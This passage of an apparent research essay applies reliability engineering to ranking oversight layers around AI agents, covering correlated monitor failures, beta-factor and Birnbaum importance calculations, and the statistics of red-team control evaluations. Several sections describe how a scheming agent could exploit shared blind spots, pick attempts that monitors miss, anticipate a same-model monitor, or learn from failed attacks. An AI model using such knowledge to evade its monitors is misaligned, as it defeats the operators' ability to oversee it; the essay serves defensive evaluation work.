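The best-known test of this assumption dates from 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million simulated inputs and compared the results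 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults involved versions from both universities. Some were subtle errors in geometry. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

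Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They added that their own study of six versions had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the UCLA study hadn't tested independence because it had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They cited a NASA-led study of 20 versions, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used a process close to the UCLA one and also rejected independence.

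Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three versions failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. But the versions' individual failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed on only about one input in a million if failures were independent, more than 600 times less often than the average version. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested. The result shows that keeping developers apart isn't enough to make their products fail independently, but it doesn't give a correction factor for AI oversight.

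### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer an explanation: some inputs are hard for everyone. They assign each input a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For two versions chosen independently,

chance both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty across inputs

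Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term in the formula for the probability that the layers fail together. The product alone is correct if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

To apply this to oversight, suppose that one harmful attempt in ten is hard to spot, and that two monitors each miss 5% of the easy attempts and 55% of the hard ones, which averages to 10%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.25% of the easy attempts and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.3% overall. This invented example also depends on the agent not choosing its attempts. If the agent can tell which attempts are hard to spot, it will make only those, and about 30% will get past both monitors.

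The protections work better together if they tend to miss different attempts. If each still misses 55% of one tenth of the attempts, but a different tenth, only 0.75% of all attempts get past both, which is less than multiplying their miss rates predicts. This is a reason to back up a monitor with a sandbox instead of another monitor, since a closed network connection works whether or not the attempt looks suspicious.

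Adding layers also helps less than it would if they failed independently. With a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible but hadn't measured, five versions were about 100 times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently, they would have been more than 100,000 times as reliable.

Improving the layers can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, if developers tune two monitors against the same red-team attempts, both will get better at catching those attempts, but a larger share of the attacks that one still misses may also get past the other.

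### The beta-factor model

In reliability engineering, common cause failures are failures with a shared origin. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the effect of redundancy. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures also affects the other components, while the rest are independent.

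Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of attempts and that β is one fifth. Both then miss the same 2% of attempts, and each separately misses another 8%:

chance both miss = 2% + (8% × 8%) ≈ 2.6%

The shared misses make up about three quarters of this total, so reducing them is worth much more than it appears when testers look at one layer at a time. The next table compares a research project that halves the first layer's separate misses with one that halves the shared misses.

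| | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss, by multiplication | Both miss, by the beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Half the first layer's separate misses | 6% | 10% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Half the shared misses | 9% | 9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The second project reduces the harm that gets through by about three times as much as the first, though it lowers each layer's miss rate by only one point. A developer who tests the layers separately and multiplies their miss rates would instead choose the first project, which lowers one layer's miss rate by four points.

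Finding β is hard. Nuclear engineers can estimate the equivalent figures from long records of pumps and valves that failed together. No comparable record exists for protections around AI agents, so testers have to measure the overlap themselves.

### Shared blind spots in oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats components as liable to fail together when they are similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Protections around an agent can be similar in the same ways.

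**Similar models.** Developers usually build monitors from language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, whoever made them.

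Buying a monitor from another company may therefore help less than hoped. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. The last column below shows the joint miss rate that these correlations imply for two monitors that each miss 10%.

| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
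|---|---|---|
| One leading model and one small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two from a panel of ten judges built on small open-weight models | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Two leading models from the same company | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Two from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

A weaker second monitor can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each wrong about 8% of the time. By the same calculation, two of them would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases. Pairing one of them with a small model that is wrong a third of the time would reduce that to about 3.6%. This supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that research should often favour techniques that fail differently over more reliable ones that fail in the same way. But a monitor that is wrong a third of the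 time could raise many false alarms, which would reduce usefulness.

Different kinds of automated judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little. Nobody was trying to fool the judges in any of these studies, so the figures are only a rough guide to monitors that face a red team.

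Using similar models as the monitor and the agent creates a further problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A monitor built on the agent's own model may likewise accept a bad justification that the agent finds convincing. An agent working against its operators might also predict more accurately what such a monitor will notice.

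**Common infrastructure.** If the logging software loses part of a session, neither the monitor nor the human auditor can see that part. A single access-control system may both enforce the sandbox and protect the monitor's settings. Some shared failures are less dangerous by design. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, refuses all requests if it goes down, so an outage interrupts work rather than reducing safety. Layers can also share a budget. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to bear the cost of safety as a possible shared failure mode, and a company in a hurry might loosen its sandbox and cut back its reviews at the same time.

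**Auditors who depend on the monitor.** Suppose the monitor misses 10% of attempts and an engineer misses 10% of those she reads. If she read everything and her misses were independent of the monitor's, 1% of attempts would get past both. If she reads only what the monitor flags, 10% never reach her and she misses a tenth of the rest, so 19% get through. Reading a random 5% of unflagged work as well lowers the total only to about 18.6%, but it also lets the company estimate what the monitor misses.

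An AI-written summary creates the same dependence even when she receives the right cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents also create data and environments for testing models, and summarise and analyse the results. The tests can therefore miss the same harms as the protections. If the agent, the monitor and the scoring software all overlook the same kind of harm, the safety score will be too high and the results won't show the error.

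### The value of an imperfect check

A protection that misses a lot can still be worth adding. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticizing a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour would instead measure how much safer the laboratory becomes when a model assists the staff. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an assistant spots 70%, Radpour calculates that together they miss only 6%, so the assistant raises the share spotted from 80% to 94%.

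The principle is right, but the 6% comes from multiplying 20% by 30%, which assumes the assistant catches the hazards the researcher misses as often as it catches hazards in general. It may catch fewer. If it catches only 40% of the researcher's misses, the two together catch 88% of hazards, and if it catches none, they catch 80%, the same as the researcher alone. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case but expects them to be rare when an AI acts as an auditor, because software doesn't get tired or bored. This is plausible for lapses of attention but less so for hazards that are obscure to everyone, since models learn largely from what people have written.

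People may also check less carefully when they have an assistant. If the assistant catches 70% of what the researcher misses, her own detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the laboratory became less safe than it was without the assistant. If it catches 40%, her rate could fall only to 67%. Studies that measure the person and the assistant together include both the errors the assistant catches and any loss of care, without assuming that the two fail independently. Radpour cites one in medicine in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

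A red team deliberately searches for gaps between the layers, unlike the accidental hazards that a researcher and her assistant check for in a laboratory. The value of an imperfect check on an AI agent therefore depends on how many attempts it stops when the red team knows about it and is trying to get past all the layers at once.

### Tests with one layer removed

Testers can measure this value by testing the whole protocol, then testing it again with one layer removed. In the beta-factor example, 2.6% of attempts succeed against both layers and 10% succeed when either one is removed, so each layer prevents 7.4 successes per 100 attempts when the other is in place. The same three results also show that the layers' failures are dependent, because independent layers would let through only 1% of attempts. Reliability engineers use importance measures to rank components from results like these.

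The red team needs to prepare new attempts for each version of the protocol, as it does for each new setting. If it reuses attempts planned around a closed sandbox, few of them will use the internet, and the sandbox will seem to add almost no safety.

Removing layers one at a time can also understate their value when two layers do the same job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a sandbox and two very similar monitors, and 5% of attempts succeed. Removing one monitor raises that to 5.5%, but removing both raises it to 30%. Each monitor appears to stop only 0.5% of attempts, though together they stop 25%, so the company could safely drop one but not both.

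Testing every combination of three layers takes eight versions of the protocol, and ten layers would take 1,024. An evaluation can use fewer versions by testing only the full protocol, each version that lacks one layer, and versions that lack a pair of layers with a similar design or shared infrastructure.

Measuring the overlap between monitors takes even less work. Testers can run every monitor on every attempt, even after another monitor has flagged it, and count the attempts that all of them miss. Knight and Leveson found the shared failures the same way, by running all 27 programs on every input.

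## How large must a measured difference be before it counts?

Testers can make only a limited number of attempts, so two equally safe protocols may get different scores by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team makes 200 attempts against each of two protocols. Protocol A stops 180 of them (90%) and protocol B stops 170 (85%). If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random error, is

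√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 3.3 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 5 points, plus or minus about 6.5. The result is consistent with A being 11.5 points safer than B, but also with A being 1.5 points less safe.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If A really is 5 points safer, 200 attempts against each protocol give only about a one-in-three chance of an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 680 attempts each:

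attempts per protocol = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 680

The 7.85 comes from choosing 95% confidence and 80% power. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a general version of this formula for language model tests and recommends using it to check whether a test can detect the difference of interest.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts. This is a serious problem for tests that remove one layer. In the earlier example with two similar monitors, removing one raised the share of successful attempts from 5% to 5.5%, and removing both raised it to 30%. Detecting the effect of removing both would take about 30 attempts per version, while detecting the effect of removing one would take about 31,000 per version.

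Usefulness scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even with a setting that should make a model choose the same words every time. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

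A single run could therefore make a protocol seem to reduce usefulness by four points when it doesn't reduce it at all. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the variation typical of their data, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Few evaluators allow for this variation. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, states that most published scores have no error bars.

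### Repeated attempts on the same task

The calculation for A and B treats 200 attempts as independent. That would be wrong if the red team made five attempts on each of 40 tasks, because all five might succeed when a task gives the agent access to customer records and fail when it doesn't.

Ordinary tasks show the same pattern. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. If every try at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, five tries would solve 88% of the tasks at least once. The actual figure was 52.9%, because the agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

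The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, rather than from differences between tries at the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and the use of tools. A standard adjustment converts the number of attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

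equivalent attempts = attempts/(1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation)

With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, 200 attempts give about as much information as 67 independent ones. If A and B each faced a separate set of 40 tasks, the interval would widen from ±6.5 points to about ±11. The correlation may be quite different for harmful attempts than for GAIA questions, so testers need to estimate it from their own results.

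For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks is better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when the variation between tasks is five times the variation within a task. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Ignoring the dependence between questions can make a test look far more precise than it is. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

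Repeating the same 40 tasks gives a more precise estimate of performance on those tasks, but it can't remove the uncertainty from having chosen those 40. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. A ranking of research needs the wider measure, because any improvement will have to work on tasks that the agent hasn't been given yet.

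### Paired comparisons

Testers can often narrow the interval by comparing protocols on the same attempts. Suppose they ran the same 200 attempts against both A and B and got the following results.

| | B stops it | B lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| A stops it | 165 | 15 |
| A lets it through | 5 | 15 |

The safety scores are still 90% and 85%. But the protocols had the same result on 180 attempts, so only the other 20 show which is safer, and A did better on 15 of those. If the protocols were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The interval is now 5 points plus or minus 4.3, which excludes zero. Reaching 80% power would take about 310 attempts instead of 680. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the attempts where the results differ, for comparisons like this.

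A control evaluation usually can't get the full benefit of pairing, because the red team should plan new attempts for each protocol. Testers can instead pair the results by task, comparing the red team's best attempt against A with its best attempt against B. If the correlation between the paired results is 0.3, the interval shrinks only from ±6.5 to ±5.4.

The correlation could also be lower than that. Miller expects even unrelated models' scores on the same questions to be positively correlated, since some questions are hard for most models. Two monitors probably do badly on many of the same tasks, but a monitor and a sandbox may not, so pairing may not help much when testers compare different kinds of layer.

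### When no attempt succeeds

A protocol that stops every attempt in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If 1% of attempts succeed on average, 300 independent attempts will include no successes about 5% of the time. So if a test has no successes in 300 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

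If a protocol fails to stop 1% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. If one success is enough to do the harm, a protocol that stopped every attack in testing could still be more likely than not to fail over 100 attempts.

Perfect records also give little help in ranking protocols. Two protocols that each stop all 300 attempts would get the same score, even if their true failure rates were 1% and 0.01%. Even when tests do record failures, telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power would take about 4,700 independent attempts against each protocol.

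Software engineers have faced this problem for decades in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered someone who starts with no knowledge of how reliable a program is and then watches it run without failing. Under their assumptions,

chance of no failure in the next s hours = t/(t + s)

where t is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 hours, there is a 50% chance that the program will run for another 1,000. Applied to attempts instead of hours, the formula gives a 50% chance that a protocol which has stopped 300 attempts will stop the next 300.

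Civil aircraft are required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To establish a median time to failure that long from testing alone, engineers would have to run the software for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, without failure. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear early, so later fixes help less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

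Other evidence can help, but not enough. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, a similar calculation puts the expected chance of success for the next product at 11/12. Engineers who need a median of a million hours and test for only a thousand have to be almost convinced before they start testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought better statistics wouldn't fix this, because the basic problem is a lack of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

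Littlewood and Strigini discuss one solution, which is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need software this reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to achieve a lower failure rate. For an agent, the equivalent is to limit what a successful attempt can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on a failure rate too low to measure.

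### The worst attempt tried

Littlewood and Strigini's calculations apply only if the test resembles real use. An agent working against its operators can choose attempts that the red team never thought of. Apart from sampling error, the measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker with the red team's powers could achieve.

This can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, protocol A is a complicated monitor with weaknesses that take a long time to find. Protocol B is a simple sandbox with a few possible escape routes, and the red team has explored nearly all of them.

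| Protocol | Measured failure rate | Failure rate against the best possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 22% |

A is ahead by 10 points in the test, but B is 8 points safer in the worst case. More attempts of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain. With 10,000 independent attempts against each protocol, the interval for A's lead would be about 10 points plus or minus 1. The red team would have to find better attacks to discover the mistake.

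Testers can also overestimate how good an attack is. Suppose the red team tries 20 strategies, with 50 attempts each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 10%. By chance, the highest-scoring strategy will typically succeed in nine of its 50 attempts, or 18%. If the testers report 18% as the protocol's failure rate, it is no longer a lower bound. They should test that strategy again on new tasks and report the new result.

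### Security measured by effort

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker needs. Official security ratings at the time depended on the safeguards that developers had built into a system, which didn't tell users how well it would resist an attack. Reliability engineers ask how long a system runs before it fails. Time is a poor measure for deliberate attacks, because even a badly protected system can run forever without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort:

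R(e) = chance that a breach takes more than effort e

Effort could include money, time, skill, experience, practice on a different system, or even the size of a bribe.

Littlewood and colleagues left open how R(e) changes as effort grows. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make each further hour less likely to produce a successful attack. But they also learn from failed attempts, which would make later hours more productive. These effects might roughly cancel out. Some systems might also withstand unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would never fall to zero. It is also unclear whether ten attackers who each spend a day are equivalent to one who spends ten days.

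A failed attack can still be valuable to the attacker. Someone who has ruled out half the possible passwords is closer to getting in and could sell that knowledge. A safety score counts every failed attempt as a complete success for the protocol, even if the agent has learned which routes to avoid.

Littlewood and colleagues suggested answering such questions through experiments with "tame" attackers, who would have permission to break into a chosen system while researchers recorded their effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment. A red team in a control evaluation is also a tame attacker, so testers could record its effort similarly.

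Suppose the testers in the last example measure the best attack found after 5, 20 and 60 days of work against each protocol.

| Red-team effort | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10% | 20% |
| 20 days | 18% | 21% |
| 60 days | 27% | 22% |

A is safer against an attacker who puts in little effort. If straight lines join the measured points, the protocols are equally safe at 35 days, and B is safer after that. A's failure rate is still rising quickly at 60 days, so the red team probably hasn't found A's worst weaknesses. B's failure rate has barely changed, which is reassuring, although the team may have run out of ideas.

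### Equal effort and uncertain rankings

For a fair comparison, testers should give the red team the same resources against each protocol and report what they were, including staff time, computing and the number of attempts. Even then, the attacks may not be equally strong. A team that specialises in fooling monitors may waste much of its time on a sandbox, and a team that attacks one protocol after another will use what it learned from the first on the second. Testers can reduce both problems by using several teams with different skills and varying the order in which they attack the protocols.

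Using several teams also shows how much the results depend on who attacks. Two hundred attempts by one team are clustered, like repeated attempts on one task, and are weak evidence of what another team would find. If three of four teams rank B as safer, that is useful to know even if A has the better average score.

Testers should report results at several levels of red-team effort, since a single score can't show whether the protocols' ranking changes with effort. If the red team stops after 60 days without a breach, testers should report that a breach takes more than 60 days of that team's effort, not that the protocol is secure.

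The ranking needs its own measure of uncertainty. One method is to draw a new set of tasks at random from those in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate both safety scores. Testers do this thousands of times and count how often each protocol comes first. They need to include all the attempts on each task they draw, because attempts on the same task are not independent.

The same 5-point lead can support very different levels of confidence. If the testers had no reason to favour either protocol beforehand, the chance that A is really safer against these attacks is about:

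- 81% with five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5;
- 94% with 200 independent attempts against each protocol;
- 99% with the paired results in the earlier table.

None of these figures allows for attacks that the red team missed.

The confidence a company needs depends on the decision. If A and B are equally useful and cost the same, a company that has to choose today should pick A even if it is only 81% confident that A is safer, because it has no better evidence for B. It should want stronger evidence before giving up much useful work for A's extra safety, or before committing a year of research to the layer that seems to explain the difference.

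## How does a test result become a ranking of research?

Even a reliable comparison of two protocols doesn't rank research on their layers. That ranking depends on each layer's marginal value, which is the product of two factors:

harm prevented per unit of effort = harm prevented per point of improvement × points of improvement per unit of effort

A control evaluation informs only the first factor, the value of raising a layer's success rate by one percentage point. The second, how many points a given amount of research would add, depends mostly on how mature the technology is and whether anyone has a promising idea for improving it. Developers who repeat an evaluation every year and record what they spent can see how much past work improved the success rate, but progress made by fixing the easy problems is a poor predictor of the next year's progress. Developers without such records have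 to rely on judgement, such as expert estimates of tractability.

### Harm per attempt

To estimate the first factor, testers need a model of how the layers combine. A simple one is

harm per attempt = (1 − c)(1 − mhq)

where c is the chance that containment holds, meaning that the sandbox and permission limits defeat the attempt by themselves. The other letters describe what happens to attempts that get past containment. The monitor flags one with probability m, an auditor opens the flag and recognises the harm with probability h, and the response then comes in time with probability q, which depends on how early the flag came as well as how fast people act. Each successful attempt counts as one unit of harm.

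With the invented values c = 0.5, m = 0.8, h = 0.7 and q = 0.5, half the attempts get past containment. Monitoring, audit and response together stop 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of those, so 72% succeed, and the harm per attempt is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36.

The next table shows how much the harm falls when developers raise one of the four chances by ten points and leave the others unchanged. The last column repeats the calculation for a company whose auditors recognise every harmful case and always respond in time. That company's harm starts at 0.10.

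| Ten points more on | Harm removed if h = 0.7 and q = 0.5 | Harm removed if h = q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment (c) | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| Timely response (q) | 0.028 | already perfect |
| Recognition (h) | 0.020 | already perfect |
| Monitoring (m) | 0.0175 | 0.050 |

In the first company, a better monitor ranks last. Most of the extra flags don't stop an attempt, because the auditor misjudges them or the response is too late. In the second company, every extra flag stops an attempt, and monitoring is worth two and a half times as much as containment. With these values of c and m, the order switches when hq reaches about 0.77.

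Testers who assume perfect audits and count every flag as a success are using the last column. If that column doesn't describe their company, they could recommend the wrong research even if they measure c and m perfectly.

Testers measure m, h and q only on attempts that got past the earlier protections, so the formula already accounts for dependence between the current layers. But improving one layer may change which attempts reach the next, in which case testers have to measure again.

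### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have a name for the slopes behind this table. The Birnbaum importance of a component is the rate at which the whole system's reliability changes as that component's reliability changes, with the other components held constant. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, traces the measure to a proposal by Z. W. Birnbaum in 1969. Applied to harm per attempt, the slopes are:

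- containment: 1 − mhq = 0.72
- response: (1 − c)mh = 0.28
- recognition: (1 − c)mq = 0.20
- monitoring: (1 − c)hq = 0.175

Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the component determines whether the system succeeds or fails. Containment determines the outcome in 72% of attempts, because the other protections would fail to stop them. Monitoring determines the outcome in the 17.5% of attempts that get past containment and that the auditor and the response would stop if monitoring flagged them.

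Tests that remove one layer at a time would misleadingly rank monitoring, audits and response as equal. Switching off any one of them raises harm from 0.36 to 0.50, because each is useless without the other two. Such a test measures what the company would lose without a layer, while the slopes measure what it would gain by improving one. Dividing the 0.14 increase in harm by each layer's current success rate recovers the slopes of 0.175, 0.20 and 0.28.

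According to Rausand, when the components of a simple system are in series, meaning all of them must work, the weakest has the steepest slope. When they are in parallel, meaning any one is enough, the strongest does. Monitoring, recognition and response are in series. In the first company, response is the weakest, followed by recognition and then monitoring, so response has the steepest slope of the three. Containment is in parallel with this chain. It stops 50% of attempts, while the chain stops 28% of the attempts that reach it, so containment has the steeper slope.

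Among parallel components, a layer is most valuable when its backup is poor. Radpour's figures for laboratory safety follow the same pattern. The assistant that adds 14 points for an alert researcher would add 35 for a tired one on a night shift who spots only 50% of hazards, again assuming that the assistant's errors are independent of the researcher's.

The slopes can also be too similar to give a clear ranking. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives an example of three components in series that work 95%, 99% and 96% of the time. Their slopes are 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94. The least reliable component has the steepest slope, but the gap is so narrow that a small difference in cost would change the order.

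### How far each layer could improve

A component's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own reliability. If the other layers are the same, a sandbox that holds 99.9% of the time has the same slope as one that holds half the time, even though improving the more reliable one would gain almost nothing. A second measure, the improvement potential, multiplies the slope by the component's remaining probability of failure. For the first company, perfect containment would remove all 0.36 of the harm, a perfect response 0.14, perfect recognition 0.06 and a perfect monitor 0.035. Research that produced a perfect monitor would therefore still leave this company with about 90% of its harm.

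Nobody can make a layer perfect, so Rausand also describes a credible improvement potential, which uses the best level developers could realistically reach. Suppose research could raise timely responses from 50% to 90%, but containment only from 50% to 55%, because the agent needs most of its access to do its work. Improving response would then reduce the risk by 0.112 and improving containment by 0.036, even though containment has the steeper slope.

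These measures can disagree in other ways too. In the company with perfect audits and responses, making either containment or monitoring perfect would remove the remaining 0.10, so the two have equal improvement potential, but monitoring's slope is much steeper. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) examines a system that works if any two of its three components work, where a measure based on covariance tends to rank the components in the opposite order from Birnbaum's. Anyone who calls monitoring the "most important" layer should therefore name the measure. For choosing the next project, credible improvement potential is the most useful of the measures described here because it starts from what the project might achieve.

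### Dividing by cost

The ten-point improvements in the table may have very different costs. If ten points of containment cost eight times as much as ten points of monitoring, then the money that removes 0.0175 through monitoring removes only 0.072/8 = 0.009 through containment. Monitoring then leads even in the first company, where it had the lowest slope. Containment keeps its lead only if it costs less than about 4.1 times as much per point as monitoring.

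The next table adds invented costs for all four. The last column assumes that the company has already spent one engineer-year on monitoring, which raised m to 0.9, and that a second year would add only five more points.

| Improvement | Engineer-years per ten points | Harm removed by the first engineer-year | Harm removed by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 8 | 0.0090 | 0.0086 |
| Timely response | 4 | 0.0070 | 0.0079 |
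| Recognition | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 0.0175 | 0.0088 |

Research on monitoring is the most valuable in the first year, and research on recognition is the most valuable in the second. Monitoring drops in the ranking because further gains are harder to get. Recognition and response become more valuable because the better monitor sends them more real cases, and containment becomes slightly less valuable because it now has a better backup. The company could therefore make the ranking out of date within a year by following it.

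The software company PTC warns in the manual for its reliability tools that a slight improvement to a turbine blade probably costs far more than a better O-ring, and that improvements are generally cheaper early in a component's development. It recommends using importance measures as a guide to which components deserve consideration, without letting them decide automatically.

Managers should also evaluate the parts of a large project together, because their combined gain can exceed the sum of their separate gains. In the first company, perfect recognition alone removes 0.06 and a perfect response alone removes 0.14, but together they remove 0.26 rather than 0.20. Two teams that each propose half of this work could therefore both rank below a containment project that their combined proposal would beat.

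### Diminishing returns

The fall in the value of monitoring after one year is an example of diminishing returns. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, when extra spending helps less and less. The company's net benefit is

(chance of a breach before − chance of a breach after) × potential loss − spending

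where each chance is conditional on an attack, and the potential loss already includes the chance that an attack occurs. The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

It is natural to suppose that the most vulnerable asset deserves the most money. Gordon and Loeb show that this depends on how quickly spending reduces vulnerability. They study two families of functions. If v is the chance that an attack succeeds before any extra spending, then spending z dollars reduces it to

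first family: v/(αz + 1)^β

second family: v^(αz + 1)

where α and β measure how productive the spending is.

With their values of α = 0.00001 and β = 1 and a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend more on more vulnerable assets in the first family, from nothing if v is 25% or less to about $41,000 if v is 50% and $100,000 if v is 100%. In the second family, it should spend money only when v is between roughly 10% and 70%. If v is 50%, it should spend about $47,000, which reduces the chance of a breach to 36% and prevents about $56,000 of expected loss. If v is 90%, the same $47,000 reduces the chance of a breach only to about 86% and prevents about $17,000 of expected loss, so the company should spend nothing.

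Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a business unit, which is too expensive to protect because it can leak through so many employees and contacts. An agent with broad access to a company's systems might be similar. If a control evaluation finds that containment rarely holds for this agent, a manager may conclude that containment needs the most research. The low score is evidence that there is a lot of harm to prevent, but it is little help in estimating how much of that harm an affordable project would prevent.

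For both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the extra spending. This limit depends on the form of the two functions, and under weaker assumptions the justified share can rise to 100%. The model also excludes catastrophic losses and assumes no fixed costs to start a new line of work, but a research team may need months to build a test environment before it improves anything.

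The model assumes diminishing returns, which may not hold for sandboxes. Suppose an agent has ten ways to reach the internet and can find any of them quickly. Closing nine might do almost nothing, and closing the tenth might then stop most attempts. An evaluation halfway through this work would measure a slope near zero and make the project look like a failure. Monitors probably fit the assumption better, since developers can usually fix the most common misses first and gain something from each fix.

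### Shapley values

When several layers stop an attempt together, it is unclear how much credit each deserves. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide it. Suppose the company adds the layers one at a time. Each layer gets credit for the harm it prevents beyond what the layers already in place prevent, averaged over every possible order.

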